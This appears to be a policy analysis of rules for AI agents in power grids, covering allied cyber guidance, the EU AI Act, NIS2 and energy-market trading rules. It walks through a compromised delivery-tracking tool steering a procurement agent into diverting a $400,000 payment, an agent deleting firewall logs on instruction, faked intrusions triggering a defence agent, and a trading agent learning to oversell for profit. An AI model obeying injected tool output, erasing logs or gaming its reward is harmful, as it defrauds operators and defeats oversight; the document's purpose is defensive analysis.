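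Staff need to know how often the AI raises false alarms compared with real ones. Suppose a utility has 1,000 transformers, of which 10 will fail next month. A model that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 sound ones produces about 59 warnings, about 50 of them false. The model is fairly accurate, yet an engineer who follows up a warning will find nothing wrong about five times out of six.

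Companies should log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of staff and ordinary machines, so that an investigator can tell an engineer's actions from those of her AI assistant.

The agencies also suggest contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features in their products, report any sign that the AI gives improper advice, and let the operator switch features off. Nobody at the transmission company knew to look for the feature its supplier had added for entering line limits, so an off switch would have helped only if the feature had been off by default.

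### When the AI fails

Section 4.2 of the principles, on fail-safes, says that adding AI to a control network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. It advises companies to include these in their safety procedures and incident plans, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI, and to plan for attacks on the AI as well as ordinary failures. The aim is to keep a failure of the AI from disrupting critical operations.

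The section is short and leaves the choice of safe state to each sector. This choice is difficult on a grid, because stopping is not always safe. Suppose an agent that is replacing line A with line C crashes after opening A but before closing C. The district then depends on line B alone, and freezing the equipment would keep it that way. A preset rule to close A again would restore the old arrangement, but would be dangerous if the agent had opened A because of a fault. The utility therefore needs a fallback for each stage of the work. CISA and its partners do not cover what should happen if the AI hands over and nobody answers.

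### Five groups of risk

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the risks of agents into five groups and illustrates each with a scenario.

| Group | What goes wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only at the start | An attacker takes over a scheduling tool, and a customer-support agent relies on old permissions to open accounts |
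| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way or follows a harmful instruction | An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents | Agents hand each other vague tasks until the system strains, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents share a decision that turns out wrong, and their separate logs do not show where the error began |

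The procurement scenario deserves a closer look because the logs appear normal throughout. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. With some invented details, the attack on an electricity company might go like this:

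1. The agent asks a delivery-tracking tool whether a transformer has shipped. The attacker controls the tool, which returns a delivery date and a note that the supplier has a new bank account.
2. The agent changes the bank details in the contract. It has permission to edit contracts.
3. The agent approves an invoice for $400,000. It has permission to approve payments.
4. A payment agent finds a valid approval and sends the money to the attacker.

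The log contains a delivery query, a contract edit, an approval and a payment, all under the correct identities and within their permissions. Security engineers call the procurement agent a confused deputy, because somebody without authority has tricked it into using its own authority. The attacker never logged in to the finance system, so a program that looks for unusual logins will find nothing. To discover the fraud, an investigator would need to know that the new bank details came from the delivery tool, so the log must record the source of each instruction as well as the agent's actions.

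### Identities and permissions that expire

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity. Typically, the agent holds a secret key, and a register lists the matching public key and the agent's role. When the agent requests an important action, the service sends it a fresh random number. The agent signs the number with its secret key, and the service checks the signature. An eavesdropper who copies the reply cannot use it later, because the next number will be different. The service refuses any agent or key that is not in the register.

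This keeps out impostors, but it would not have stopped the theft, because the procurement agent made every request itself. The agencies also want a central policy to decide on each request as the agent makes it, instead of once at the start. That helps only if the policy is specific enough. If it lets the agent edit any part of a contract, the agent passes the check every time. A policy that let it change delivery dates but not bank accounts would have stopped the attack at step 2.

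Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and when one agent delegates authority to another, the delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. For example, a dispatcher might let a planning agent use a battery until six in the evening, and the planning agent might let a second agent discharge it until five. After five, the battery's controller would refuse the second agent without anyone having to withdraw the permission. Under NERC's mandatory access rules, the mistaken write permission in the line-limit example could last a year. Expiry needs care around physical equipment, however, because a permission that runs out halfway through a switching sequence could leave the grid in an unsafe arrangement.

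The agencies advise that the approval an action needs should depend on its stakes. Several agents must agree to an action with moderate stakes, and a person must also approve one with high stakes, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Companies should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

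Agents should also have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete log records before it is carried out. Another program, such as the gateway through which the agent calls its tools, then has to write the entries. These controls would have preserved the firewall logs in the patching scenario, but they would have done little about the procurement fraud, because the log there was accurate.

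### Only low-risk tasks

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is its most restrictive recommendation. Read strictly, this rules out most control-room work, including some that only produces advice, because network diagrams and outage plans are sensitive. It is also hard to reconcile with the approval rules for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work.

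The likely explanation is that the agencies expect companies to go further. They acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work, and they recommend widening an agent's access in phases. They also link their caution to immature security practices and standards, which suggests they may become less cautious later. In the meantime, the approval rules protect companies that have already gone further and those whose seemingly harmless tasks turn out to be risky.

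The 2025 principles are more permissive, since they accept some AI control of equipment if the company takes precautions. But both of their worked examples concern software that predicts maintenance needs, not software that acts. A cautious utility could combine the documents by limiting language-model agents to low-risk work and allowing narrower predictive models some control, though neither document explicitly makes that distinction.

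### Whether people are too slow for cyber defence

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, argue that rules based on human approval fail when a safe response must come faster than a person can decide. They call this the governance latency gap. Their example is a grid that must isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, while authorisation procedures take minutes or longer. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* adds that human review can be a disadvantage as well as a safeguard when only one side works at machine speed.

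Attackers have become faster. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 30 November, reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion, including at critical infrastructure organisations. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) had already urged defenders to use AI to respond faster. They did so less than two months after the same agencies recommended agents only for low-risk tasks. Utilities may find the two positions confusing, but they are compatible because AI can speed up detection without acting alone.

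Yazdinejad and colleagues want people to make the decision in advance, when they design the system. An "autonomy envelope" lists the actions a defence system may take without asking, such as isolating part of a network or rerouting control traffic. It also lists equipment the system must never alter automatically, such as the settings of protective relays, and it limits how long an action may last unless a person renews it. If the system's sensors fail or its confidence drops, it falls back to a preset mode. An escalation threshold determines when a person takes over:

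*escalate if t > T, or confidence < τ<sub>C</sub>, or risk > τ<sub>R</sub>, or externality > τ<sub>X</sub>*

Here *t* is presumably the time the system has been acting alone. Confidence is how sure the system is of its assessment, risk is the harm its response could do, and externality is the effect on other organisations. The utility and its regulator choose the limits on the right-hand side. If any one of the four conditions is met, the system must ask for authorisation or drop to a mode with fewer powers.

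Suppose the limits are ten minutes, 90% confidence, no loss of supply and no effect on neighbours. At 2:14 a.m. the system detects forged commands from a maintenance laptop in a substation. It is 97% confident, and disconnecting the laptop affects nobody else, so it disconnects it at once. If the laptop shared a connection with a neighbouring company's equipment, the system would have to ask first. If nobody has responded when the time limit runs out at 2:24, the formula does not specify whether the laptop stays disconnected. Keeping it disconnected is clearly right for a laptop, but less clearly right for the substation's only link to the control room.

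The envelope is a sensible design, but the argument that defence needs an agent is weaker than it looks. If isolating a substation means opening its breakers, the envelope forbids the system from doing so without a person, and protective relays already open breakers in a fraction of a second when they detect a fault. If it means cutting a network connection, a fixed rule can do that in milliseconds, and the paper doesn't count fixed rules as agentic. Approving responses in advance makes sense when speed matters, but speed is a poor reason to let an agent choose among them, especially since a language model may take several seconds to answer. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

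It is also unclear how many attacks need a response at that speed. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that "machine speed" describes only a very small subset of attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. CISA's November alert advises organisations to name people who can carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. This keeps a person in charge but saves the time spent working out what is allowed.

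Whether the envelope fits the advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks depends on which actions it permits. Blocking an outside address for ten minutes is easy to reverse and does little harm if the alarm was false, so an agent could do it under both the envelope and the advice. Isolating a substation's network or rerouting its control traffic is riskier, because operators may be unable to monitor the equipment. The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand, but the envelope lets the system take these actions without approval. An attacker might exploit this by faking intrusions at twenty substations so that the defence system cuts them off from the control room.

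NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little from a failed attempt, whereas a utility that wrongly isolates its own substations causes the disruption the attacker wanted. As with agents that operate the grid, the safest compromise is probably to let defensive agents take only actions that the utility could survive even if every one were a mistake, and to leave the rest to a person with a rehearsed plan.

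### Uptake and revisions

Both documents are voluntary. The 2025 principles state this, and the guidance on agents is general advice that disclaims liability for losses from relying on it. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* calls on US agencies to set mandatory minimum requirements instead, including a documented way for people to override consequential decisions and a log of every autonomous action.

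There is little public evidence that utilities follow the advice. BP and several security companies contributed to the 2025 principles, which shows interest but not adoption. FERC's 2026 audits found that companies handled AI tools' access differently, so the advice had not led to a common practice. CISA may also struggle to promote it. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that former officials and industry leaders fear the agency can no longer help utilities prepare for AI-driven attacks.

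The agencies have not visibly changed their position since publication. The version history of the 2025 principles lists only the original version. Canada issued its own edition of the guidance on agents in July 2026 and modified the page in September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) still recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) comes closest to adding to this advice. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent oversteps its limits without instruction from its operator or an attacker. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes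 work. A utility whose agent had sent an unauthorised command would therefore keep the agent switched off until engineers had repaired and tested the safeguard that failed.

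## The EU AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure

The allied agencies' advice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding. For AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and only for those, the Act sets duties on risk management, logging, human oversight and incident reporting. Most of these duties start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure. Most fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the rest fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A utility that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

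### When infrastructure AI is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether point 2 covers an AI agent in these sectors therefore depends largely on whether the agent counts as a safety component.

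Recital 55, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm in a data centre is an example, since the computers run without it. The last condition suits agents badly, because an agent looks less like a safety component the more a grid depends on it.

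*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation and similar purposes, but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The recital's condition about necessity is not in the definition, and a recital cannot override an article, so an agent on which the grid depends can probably still qualify.

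The Act's definition of "safety component" fits power grids awkwardly, because it covers a component of "a product or of an AI system" and a grid is neither. Only Annex III and recital 55 make clear that lawmakers meant to include infrastructure as well.

Article 6(3) offers a way out for systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk of harm. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
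- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment
- prepare for an assessment

The provider has to document its reasoning and register the system. These exemptions will rarely help in infrastructure, because a provider can hardly argue that a system poses no significant risk if its failure would endanger people. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald also expects them to have limited practical relevance.

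### Forecasting, trading and switching

**An agent that forecasts demand** is almost certainly not high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of draft examples written before the new definition, excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that errors in those forecasts could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but sees no direct link between the system and that harm.

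**An agent that trades power** is probably outside too, although none of the examples involves trading. Its purpose is commercial, and the system operator can still correct an unsafe schedule. Electricity market rules govern its bids instead. The agent could be covered if it also controlled equipment. Suppose an aggregator's agent runs 200,000 home batteries, each discharging 5 kilowatts. If it misread a price and stopped them all at once, the grid would lose 1,000 megawatts, the output of a large power station, which could well endanger people.

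**An agent that switches lines** is the clearest candidate for the high-risk class. If its provider sells it as a way to prevent dangerous overloads, its purpose is safety. If the provider describes it as a tool for reducing energy losses, the exclusion for optimisation seems to apply. But a wrong switch could black out a hospital, so the paragraph after that exclusion should make the agent high-risk whatever the provider calls it. The Commission's examples don't include such an agent, but they class as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. An agent that carries out a shutdown should therefore be high-risk too.

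Tools that only advise are harder to classify because the Commission's examples conflict. A system that warns the control room of impending outages is not high-risk, partly because a false warning causes no outage. This reasoning doesn't account for outages that the system fails to predict. Yet the Commission treats a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk because a bridge could collapse if the system missed an object. The language model that filters alarms in Shenzhen would probably be exempt under the outage example and high-risk under the bridge example. The bridge example fits the new definition better, since that definition is based on what happens when a component fails.

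These examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission will have to revisit at least some of the electricity examples, because the definition changed during the consultation.

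### Risk management and permitted use

Throughout a system's life, Article 9 requires its provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. Before sale, the provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance.

The Act does not say how demanding the test thresholds should be. The provider of a line-switching agent could choose a maximum failure rate of one in 100 or one in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets the stricter limit takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, compared with about 300 for the looser one. A utility should therefore ask for the threshold as well as the test result.

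The Act does not set an authorisation boundary for each agent. The closest equivalent is the intended purpose and the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow. If the instructions limit an agent to 35-kilovolt lines, a utility that uses it on a 220-kilovolt line breaks the law.

Under Article 25, a utility also becomes a provider, even if it does not intend to, when it gives a general-purpose assistant a high-risk job, such as switching lines. The original supplier must then provide documentation, technical access and a list of known failures, unless it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. Suppliers of general assistants have a reason to put this exclusion in their terms, so a utility should check for it before it starts building.

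### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It lists minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For a grid agent, the provider decides which events the system needs to record.

The online essay *Agentic AI in Regulated Infrastructure* overstates the Act's logging requirement when it lists input data, outputs and human overrides as compulsory contents. However, it makes a sensible proposal for a log recording, for each action, the agent's version, the trigger, what the agent observed, which rule or person authorised the action, what changed and whether the action worked.

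*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight rather than from a single output. Even a full technical log can miss these causes. It may show that a dispatcher approved a command at 14:05, but not that she thought a colleague had already checked it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for a grid, because investigating a failure can take longer. If a utility had been running an agent during the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the six-month minimum would have allowed it to delete the logs at the end of October, but the expert panel didn't publish its final report until March 2026. A utility could reasonably keep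 logs for several years, and its contract with the supplier should secure access to any logs the supplier holds.

### Human oversight and the power to stop

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

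These rules require that a person be able to intervene, but they don't require a human in the loop who approves each action first. The Act's drafters did require prior confirmation by two people for remote biometric identification, but they wrote no such rule for infrastructure. An agent that switches lines on its own could therefore comply.

The article also does not specify when an agent must escalate to a person, how quickly that person must respond or what happens if nobody does. A single stop button is not enough on a grid, because the agent may be halfway through a switching plan when somebody presses it.

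The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Control room staff must therefore be able to do the work without the agent at short notice, which the takeover drills in A-CPES would test.

### Whether people catch the errors

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Experiments in medicine suggest that being aware of this bias does little to prevent it.

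In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

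In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases each to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had had 20 hours of AI training. Half of the doctors saw correct advice from a language model in every case, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%.

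The experiments show that people often leave a machine's errors uncorrected, but neither had a group working without AI, so they don't show that people would do better alone. Control rooms also differ from clinics in that a dispatcher can check a switching plan with a power-flow program, whereas a radiologist has no such tool for a mammogram. But a dispatcher may have only a few minutes.

A regulator would struggle to check compliance with the Act's human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. The division of duties makes this harder. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act splits responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable awareness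 of this bias, but the utility decides how many alarms a dispatcher handles, how long the shift lasts and whether anyone gets into trouble for rejecting the agent's advice.

A utility could measure human oversight by planting errors in an agent's recommendations on a training simulator. If it mixed 20 wrong recommendations into 200 and the dispatchers caught 12, it could estimate that human approval removes about 60% of the agent's errors, and use that figure in its safety assessment. The Act does not require such a test, but it would be better evidence of effective oversight than a certificate showing that staff attended a course on automation bias.

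### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The report is generally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, but within ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The provider can submit an incomplete initial report. A utility that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority.

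The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts, since power is usually restored. Deaths and serious damage to property are reportable under other parts of the definition of a serious incident, but with longer deadlines. The European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) in September, almost two months after the legal deadline for the guidance, and asked for views on the overlap with other reporting laws.

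The overlap matters because the AI Act requires providers of Annex III systems to report only violations of fundamental rights if they already have an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. If the EU's cyber-security rules count as equivalent, a utility that built its own agent might never have to tell the AI authority that the agent had caused an outage.

The provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. An agent that updates its memory could destroy evidence if it keeps running, so a utility should save a copy of the agent's memory and settings as soon as something goes wrong.

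The Act does not settle who pays for the damage, which is mainly a matter for EU product liability and national law.

### When the rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, published nine days earlier, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Date | What applies |
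|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General start date, including incident reporting under Article 73 |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification, requirements and duties for Annex III systems, including infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

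The Act's incident-reporting requirement has formally applied since August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify infrastructure AI as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so utilities and their suppliers probably have nothing to report under it until then.

Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system placed on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Union's explanation of this rule, one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could sell its first line-switching agent in November 2027 and still be selling the same design in 2031 without meeting any of the high-risk duties, except where public authorities are the intended users. Many European grid companies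 are state-owned, but it is not obvious that this makes them public authorities.

The exemption gives providers an incentive to rush systems to market and then leave the design unchanged. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, although the Omnibus does not address this case. A utility might then keep an outdated model to avoid the new duties. The utility could avoid this problem by requiring compliance in its purchase contract, regardless of when the system was first sold.

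Standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into requirements engineers can test. If a company follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, describes EN 18228, the standard for Article 9, as newly developed. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time, but it also sets fixed dates for the high-risk rules to start, whether or not the standards are finished.

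### Two security laws

The NIS2 directive covers cyber-security in essential services, including electricity, gas and water. It makes a company's management responsible for security measures and requires the company to report significant incidents. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

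*Agentic AI in Regulated Infrastructure* warns that an agent may repair a symptom and so keep anyone from discovering a reportable incident. Suppose an intruder's software keeps crashing a communications gateway in a substation. An agent restarts the gateway within seconds, six times in one night, and the dispatchers notice nothing. The reporting deadlines do not start because nobody at the utility knows about the intrusion. The utility could prevent this by having the agent report every repair and hand over to a security analyst after, say, the second restart of the same device.

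The electricity cyber-security network code, Regulation 2024/1366, adds rules for companies whose computer systems matter for cross-border power flows. It grades companies by the potential effect of an attack on them, and requires risk assessments, security controls and checks on suppliers. Companies must share information about a cyber-attack within four hours of recognising that it is reportable. Because the code deals with attacks, it would apply if an intruder took over an AI agent that switches power lines, but not if the agent itself chose the wrong line.

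### Whether the scope is too narrow

The European Union defends the narrow definition as proportionate. It argues that the old wording left providers unable to work out whether their systems qualified as high-risk, and risked extending that class further than the dangers justified. This argument has considerable merit. If every demand forecast needed a risk-management system, formal tests and assigned overseers, some utilities would keep using worse forecasts. Infrastructure would also still be regulated without the Act, because grid codes apply whatever software runs a plant.

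The rules are weakest on advisory systems. Article 14 identifies over-reliance as a particular risk when a system gives people information or recommendations. Yet the Commission's draft excludes most advisory grid tools, in some cases because an operator makes the decision. The people most exposed to automation bias would therefore often be using systems to which Article 14 does not apply. An agent like the one in Hangzhou, which drafts a plan for dispatchers to carry out in a heatwave, might or might not be covered.

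The test also applies to one system at a time, so it does not account for the shared risk when a supplier sells the same agent to forty small plants. The failure of any one copy would endanger nobody, so each owner could conclude that its agent is not high-risk.

Neither problem requires the full set of high-risk duties. Logs and incident reports cost less than formal testing, and they would show whether advisory tools and small agents cause more harm than the Commission assumes. The EU could extend the logging and reporting duties to any AI whose output reaches a control room, and keep the other duties for systems that act.

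## Electricity market rules for automated bidding

An AI agent that only trades power probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category, but electricity market rules already cover its bids. These rules bind the trading company, whether a person, a fixed program or an agent chose the bid. The simplest rule is the charge for failing to deliver, because nobody has to establish why the failure happened.

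### From a bid to an obligation

In a day-ahead auction, power stations offer energy for each hour of the next day at a minimum price. Suppose buyers need 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) for one hour. A wind farm offers 40 MWh at €5 per MWh, a hydropower plant offers 40 at €30 and a gas plant offers 40 at €100. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first, so it takes everything from the wind farm and the hydropower plant and 20 MWh from the gas plant. In most such auctions, every seller receives the price of the last offer needed, which here is €100 per MWh.

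The wind farm's owner now owes 40 MWh and can still buy or sell on the intraday market until shortly before delivery. After delivery, the system operator compares the metered output with what the owner sold and charges for any shortfall at the imbalance price, which reflects the cost of balancing the grid at the last minute.

Suppose a company's AI agent sells 40 MWh from a wind farm at €100 per MWh, but the farm delivers only 25 MWh. The company earns €4,000 from the sale and pays €4,500 for the missing 15 MWh at an imbalance price of €300 per MWh, so it loses €500. If the agent had offered 25 MWh, the company would have earned €2,500.

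The company pays the same charge whether the wind dropped, a turbine broke or the agent misread a forecast. It may be able to recover the money from the agent's supplier, depending on their contract. The charge also applies when an agent has promised one battery to two buyers and cannot serve both. It does not compensate customers who lose power, whose claims fall under liability law.

Imbalance charges are a good deterrent to overselling on average, but not in every hour. If the grid has a surplus, the imbalance price may be only €60 per MWh. The company then pays €900 for the missing 15 MWh and keeps €3,100, €600 more than it would have earned from an honest offer. An agent trained only on profit could learn to oversell whenever it expects a surplus. This may do no harm when the agent predicts correctly, but if the grid turns out to be short, overselling makes the shortage worse.

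### Article 5a of REMIT

REMIT, the EU's 2011 regulation on the integrity and transparency of wholesale energy markets, bans insider trading and market manipulation. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) amended REMIT and added Article 5a on algorithmic trading, which has applied since May 2024.

Trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically decides whether to place an order, sets details such as its timing, price or quantity, or manages it afterwards, with little or no human intervention. The definition therefore covers a ten-line script as well as an AI agent. It excludes software that only passes orders on, confirms them or processes completed trades.

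| Duty | What Article 5a requires | What a wind farm's owner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Suitable trading limits, and controls that prevent erroneous orders | Block sales above forecast output and orders more than €20 from the last trade |
| Compliance | Controls that keep the system within REMIT and the exchange's rules | Stop the agent trading with the company's other accounts |
| Continuity | Arrangements for a failure of the trading system | Keep a trader on call who can cancel all open orders |
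| Testing | Full testing and proper monitoring | Replay past price spikes before installing a new version |
| Notification | Notice to the national regulator and ACER | Declare algorithmic trading in ACER's register |
| Records | Five years of records that let the regulator monitor compliance | Keep the limits, the test results and a description of each strategy |

Under Article 5a of the EU's REMIT regulation, a national regulator can ask a company to describe its trading strategies, limits, controls and tests. Unlike a reliability coordinator, which approves a remedial action scheme before use, the regulator does not approve an agent in advance. Article 5a requires an operating envelope, but the company sets the limits itself and profits from wide ones. The article does not specify when an agent must hand over to a trader or how quickly the trader must respond.

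In an example from ACER's non-binding guidance on REMIT (2024), power for one hour had traded between €36 and €44 all session. In the last minute, a company's algorithm malfunctioned and placed 39 buy orders of 1 megawatt each at €70. The orders matched existing offers, and the closing price was €70 instead of about €40. The company reported the error too late for the exchange to cancel the trades, and also had to pay imbalance charges. The €20 limit in the table would have blocked all 39 orders.

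A company must declare its algorithms even if it rents them from a supplier. But ACER excludes "signal generators", which suggest trades that a human trader checks and enters. Article 5a therefore doesn't cover an agent that recommends selling 40 MWh if a trader types in the order, but it does if the agent passes the order to software that places it automatically. The ban on manipulation applies in both cases. Automation bias is a problem here too, since a trader who accepts 200 suggestions a day probably isn't checking many of them.

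Article 5a does not mention retraining. The safest reading is that each retrained version needs new tests, so between tests a company would have to freeze an agent that learns from its trades, as a utility would under A-CPES.

### Registration and enforcement

ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) reports that only 671 of 21,169 registered market participants had declared that they use algorithms, although automated systems accounted for 70% of the volume traded on EPEX, a large European power exchange, in 2024. The share was 44% in 2020.

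The gap is smaller than it appears from these figures, because most registered companies rarely trade. Only 2,812 were active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026. If all 671 companies that had declared algorithmic trading were among them, they made up about a quarter of active companies. Some under-reporting still seems likely, and ACER has reminded companies that failing to notify may breach REMIT. From 29 October 2027, ACER will receive a code identifying the algorithm behind each reported transaction, which should make undeclared algorithms easier to find.

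EU countries must set the maximum fine for manipulation at no less than 15% of a company's annual turnover, but the amended regulation gives no such figure for breaches of the rules on controls in Article 5a. ACER's public overview of sanctions covers five other articles, so it does not show whether any regulator has punished a company for inadequate controls.

Regulators have punished manipulation that used software. In 2024 Spain's CNMC sanctioned Neuro Energia y Gestion, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia over their conduct on the Spanish intraday market in 2022 and, in Neuro's case, early 2023. According to ACER, the companies used bots to submit large numbers of orders, most of which were allegedly not genuine and could not pass the exchange's validation. The orders were meant to slow the exchange's computers while they formed the queue, so that the companies' genuine sell orders would be first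 in line for the most profitable buyers when new capacity on the French border became available. The decisions were open to appeal.

People allegedly planned that scheme, so it is limited evidence about an agent that invents one. The remedy is more relevant. The exchange used to rank orders by arrival time, but since March 2023 it has ranked them by price. Flooding the system no longer improves an order's place in the queue, so an agent has no reason to learn to do it.

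Supervisors are also automating their own work. At a workshop in June 2026, 73% of 70 voters agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated surveillance, including AI (ACER, *Main takeaways*, 2026). ACER announced in an earlier issue of its *REMIT Quarterly* that it would begin its own cross-border investigations in the second half of the year. At the end of June, 453 possible breaches of REMIT were under review (ACER, 2026).

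### Australia's reasons for changed bids

Australian generators submit their offers the day before delivery but can change them until shortly before the market operator uses them. Each change, called a rebid, needs a reason that the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) can verify. The AER's *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2024) covers what this reason must contain and what belongs in a contemporaneous record, a fuller account the company makes at the time.

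Suppose a battery's owner offers 100 megawatts at A$50 per MWh, then raises the price to A$400 at 17:50. The regulator can use public data to check a reason such as "A rival plant failed at 17:46 and the forecast price rose from A$60 to A$400", but it cannot check "The algorithm updated its strategy", which names no event or price.

In August 2026 the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) published *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services*. It suggests records that would help the AER understand the key factors behind an automated rebid, and is meant to reduce the burden of keeping them. The suggestions are not binding until the AER amends its guideline. According to GRC Report's *Australian Energy Regulator Issues Guidance on Auto-Bidding & Third-Party Compliance Services*, the AER also expects companies to oversee automated bidding and vet their suppliers. The AER had to review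 the guideline by 30 September 2026 and used the review to ask for views on AI.

Australia's approach is more useful for an audit trail than the EU's because it requires companies to explain individual decisions. The EU's Article 5a requires companies to keep records about the trading system, such as its limits and tests, but does not clearly require them to show an investigator why a particular decision was made.

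A language model can write a plausible reason for any rebid, even if it isn't the real one. With records like those A-CPES proposes, a company could check the recorded reason by changing the forecast back from A$400 to A$60 and rerunning the decision. If the agent still raises its price, that reason was wrong.

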